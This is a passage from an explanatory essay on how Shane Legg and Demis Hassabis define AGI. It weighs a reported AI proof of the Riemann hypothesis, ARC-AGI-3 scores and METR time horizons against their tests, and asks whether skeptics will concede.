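A better objection is that it is hard to test whether a machine can pose a good conjecture. Machines have produced conjectures since at least the 1980s, when a program called Graffiti generated them about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Mathematicians published proofs of some of them. Hassabis must mean a conjecture that is deep or fruitful, and people usually learn whether a conjecture is either only much later. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis in passing in an 1859 paper, and its importance became clear as other mathematicians built on it. If an AI system posed an equally good question in 2026, nobody could be confident of its quality by 2028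 or 2029, when Hassabis expects AGI.

The two activities are also hard to separate. A long proof may need new concepts, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the new ideas in this one. Mathematicians will have to read the proof to find out whether Claude introduced a concept that opens up another field. If it did, that would count towards invention, even though Riemann posed the question.

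Einstein's work on general relativity involved the same two steps, choosing new assumptions and working out their consequences. The first step was the hard part, and he had little data from which to infer the theory. A language model given his assumptions could plausibly have worked out the consequences, and the Riemann proof makes that look even more achievable. The Einstein test is mostly about choosing the assumptions.

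Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a much broader conclusion from the proof. He thinks it marks the beginning of superintelligence and that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Legg, by contrast, judges a system by what it does worst, and a proof in number theory can't show whether the system can learn a new job over several months.

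Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects, more narrowly, that the methods behind the proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI will meet the easily checked parts of each founder's bar first. The remaining parts will need a judge to decide, for example, whether a theory is deep or a new art form is any good, and Hassabis's bar has many more of these parts than Legg's.

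### Consistency in 2026

程 reports that Hassabis sees high scores on fixed sets of test questions as, at best, improvement on narrow tasks. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to what he and Legg want to measure. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored 0.5% at launch.

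Scores have since risen quickly, to about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it ran in software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation considers 62.7% the fair score for comparing companies.

Someone looking for failures would have to decide which figure describes Astra. If the software around the model counts as part of the system, Astra has almost closed this gap, but the model alone still has an obvious gap on games that people can solve. Including the software seems fairer for judging AGI, since neither founder insists on a particular design, provided that the software is general and does not depend on knowing the games. Either way, AI went in six months from almost completely failing this test to having it within reach, which supports Legg's view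 that there are no fundamental obstacles. However, the test covers only one kind of skill, and Legg expects a long tail of weaknesses.

METR's time horizons show more about reliability. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and estimates the lengths at which a model has a 50% and an 80% chance of success. At the end of 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven.

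Even 80% is a low standard for most jobs. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten without an error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This estimate is pessimistic, because a person would notice and correct many of the errors, and a good agent may too. But a forecaster who looks only at the 50% horizon will think AI is much closer to Legg's bar than one who looks at the 80% horizon.

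Newer models have much longer horizons. By May 2026 METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks. A person in a new job learns for months, so METR would need much longer tasks to tell whether a system could do the same.

Legg and Hassabis have said little in public about how these results relate to their tests. Inc. Russia doesn't quote Legg linking his rise to 65% with the Riemann proof, and Hassabis brought his forecast date forward before the proof appeared. Neither has said which of his requirements he considers met. Knowing that would help outsiders more than another forecast date.

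### Who denies that AGI has come

Legg expected this kind of argument. In 2009 he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it arrived, but by September 2026 he himself doubted claims that it had arrived.

That doesn't make Legg guilty of what he predicted, because his definition limits how long he can deny that minimal AGI exists. To reject a claim that it does, he has to name something that typical people can do and the system can't. He did this in December 2025, with the cars and the lines in the diagram, and anyone can retest those examples on a newer model. If he can't find such a task after months of searching, he has to concede.

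Hassabis has more room to deny that the bar has been met. Whatever a system discovers, he can say that the question came from a human, that the theory isn't as deep as relativity, or that the system hasn't shown the same originality in music. Each reply might be fair, but unless he says beforehand who will judge and how many discoveries are enough, others can't tell whether AI has fallen short of the bar or he has raised it.
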